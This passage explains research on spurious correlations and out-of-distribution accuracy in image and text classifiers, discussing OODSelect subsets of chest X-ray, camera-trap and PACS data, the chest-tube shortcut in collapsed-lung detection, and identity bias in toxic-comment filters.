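The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. On Terra Incognita, which uses the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. On PACS, it was 0.81 overall and the subset where it was negative was small, so the PACS sketches contain much less of this kind of failure.

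A relationship can be negative in three quarters of the data and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose the selected X-rays make up 77% of the data, and model A is right on 72% of them and 40% of the rest, while model B is right on 70% and 80%. Model B is worse on the selected X-rays but better overall, by 72% to 65%, because the models differ far more on the rest.

A correlation measures how consistently one accuracy falls as the other rises, but not how far it falls. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data. A negative correlation does not establish that. Even the correlation of −0.60 on the X-rays accounts for only 36% of the variation between models, so the best model in-distribution could still do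 better than many others on the subset.

### Are the subsets evidence of spurious features?

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues test on separate models. On the X-rays, the correlation also stayed negative, though weaker, when the search and the test used different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data. The examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply pick hard examples.

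These checks do not rule out labelling problems as a cause. If an X-ray has the wrong label, an accurate model will tend to be marked wrong for giving the right diagnosis, while a weaker model may match the wrong label by chance. OODSelect would tend to select such examples. Most models may not get them wrong, so the comparison with the hardest examples can't exclude them. Ordinary label errors could hardly account for 77% of a dataset, but they might account for the 250 sketches in PACS. Hospitals that record the same condition differently could cause a similar effect on a larger scale.

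The selected examples share features that may help explain the result. On Terra Incognita, the selected pictures showed partly hidden bobcats or came from infrared cameras, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight, much like the training pictures. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in the presence of support devices, and in "pleural other", a category of conditions affecting the membrane around the lungs. The share without a finding was almost the same, 39% compared with 38% in the full set, so a different mix of labels does not explain the result.

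The paper gives the share of "pleural other" as 68% in the subset and 61% in the full data. These can't be shares of all X-rays, because 68% plus the 39% with no finding exceeds 100%. They may cover only the X-rays for which somebody recorded that category. The direction of the difference is still informative, but its size is hard to interpret.

The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe what distinguished the selected photographs. For Terra Incognita, the answers included frost, motion blur and reflections, but for VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs, they included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers consider these descriptions unreliable and point out that a network may use features that people can't see or name. However, subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that the search keeps finding the same structure.

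In vision-language models without task-specific training, by contrast, accuracy on the ordinary test data and accuracy on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. Neither part of the data is in-distribution for these models in the usual sense, unless their training data included the public datasets, in which case both are.

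A critic can also reply that a correlation which helps on average in a new setting is not spurious at all. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that an association such as the one between occupation and gender may hold in both old and new data and still harm the people who don't fit it. This is the same disagreement as the one between average and worst-group accuracy, and which measure matters depends on what the model is for. In the conference version of their paper, they write more cautiously that the rising line "can be" an artefact of aggregation, where the preprint has "is often".

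### Two cases from medicine and moderation

The audit and OODSelect look for patterns across many models, while a few cases identify the spurious feature itself. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of models that detect a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. The models learned to use the tube as a sign of the illness. The tube is an effect of the label, like X₂ in the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues.

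Suppose that 70% of the collapsed lungs in a dataset have a tube, no healthy lung does, and the two labels are equally common. A model that relied only on the tube would be right 85% of the time, the same as the colour-only model on the training data of Colored MNIST. Untreated patients have no tubes, so the model would classify every lung as healthy and its accuracy would fall to 50%. It would miss every collapsed lung in the patients for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

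Other medical models have had similar problems. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* cites a finding that Covid-19 detection systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. Jarvis describes earlier work by Ghassemi's group, which found that models can link age, gender and race to medical findings. A model trained mostly on older patients with pneumonia might then miss it in younger ones.

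The moderation case comes from CivilComments, a dataset of about two million public comments from news sites. If many of the abusive comments in the training data mention a particular religion, a filter can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. It would then remove harmless comments by or about members of that religion. In the OODSelect experiment, language models that were better at detecting toxic comments in-distribution tended to be worse on a selected 47% of the comments from other identity groups. This result doesn't show which words the models relied on, so it supports the general concern more than any particular explanation of it.

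Both cases concern models tested on real records, not incidents in a clinic or on a live website. They differ from coloured digits in five respects:

| | Coloured digits | Collapsed lungs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many spurious features? | One | Tubes, and possibly other equipment, hospital markings and patient characteristics | Mentions of several identities, and possibly topic and style |
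| Can people separate them from the core feature? | Yes, by making the image grey | Tubes partly, patient characteristics hardly | Hardly, since the identity may be part of the insult |
| Do people know them in advance? | Yes, by design | Tubes were a discovery, and others may remain unknown | Some identities have labels, but other cues may not |
| How far does the correlation move? | From 85% matching labels to 10% | From a strong sign to no sign in untreated patients | It depends on the site and the topic |
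| Does it reverse or weaken? | It reverses | It disappears | It probably weakens, but could reverse on some sites |

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM needs more environments when there are more spurious features. A study with X-rays from four hospitals has only four environments, but the hospitals' equipment, patients and procedures could differ in dozens of ways.

Spurious features are also harder to separate from the rest of the image in real data. Researchers can remove colour from a digit without changing the digit, but covering a chest tube in an X-ray may also hide part of the lung. Patient characteristics are even harder to remove. As Salaudeen and colleagues note, models can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to identify, so nobody knows what to cover.

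Methods that use group labels also require someone to identify the spurious feature first, as somebody had to notice the tubes in the collapsed-lung study. OODSelect can help by pointing to examples that deserve a closer look, but it requires labelled data from the new setting and many trained models.

The shift in the digits is usually harsher than a real one, in both size and direction. In the tube example, the tube becomes uninformative but not misleading, so average accuracy falls to 50% rather than 10%. Many real correlations weaken less than that, and a model that uses them may still gain on average, which fits the rising lines that Miller and colleagues found. Within the worst group, however, the difference largely disappears. A tube detector fails on collapsed lungs without tubes as completely as a colour detector fails on digits with mismatched colours, however rare such patients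 are in the data as a whole.
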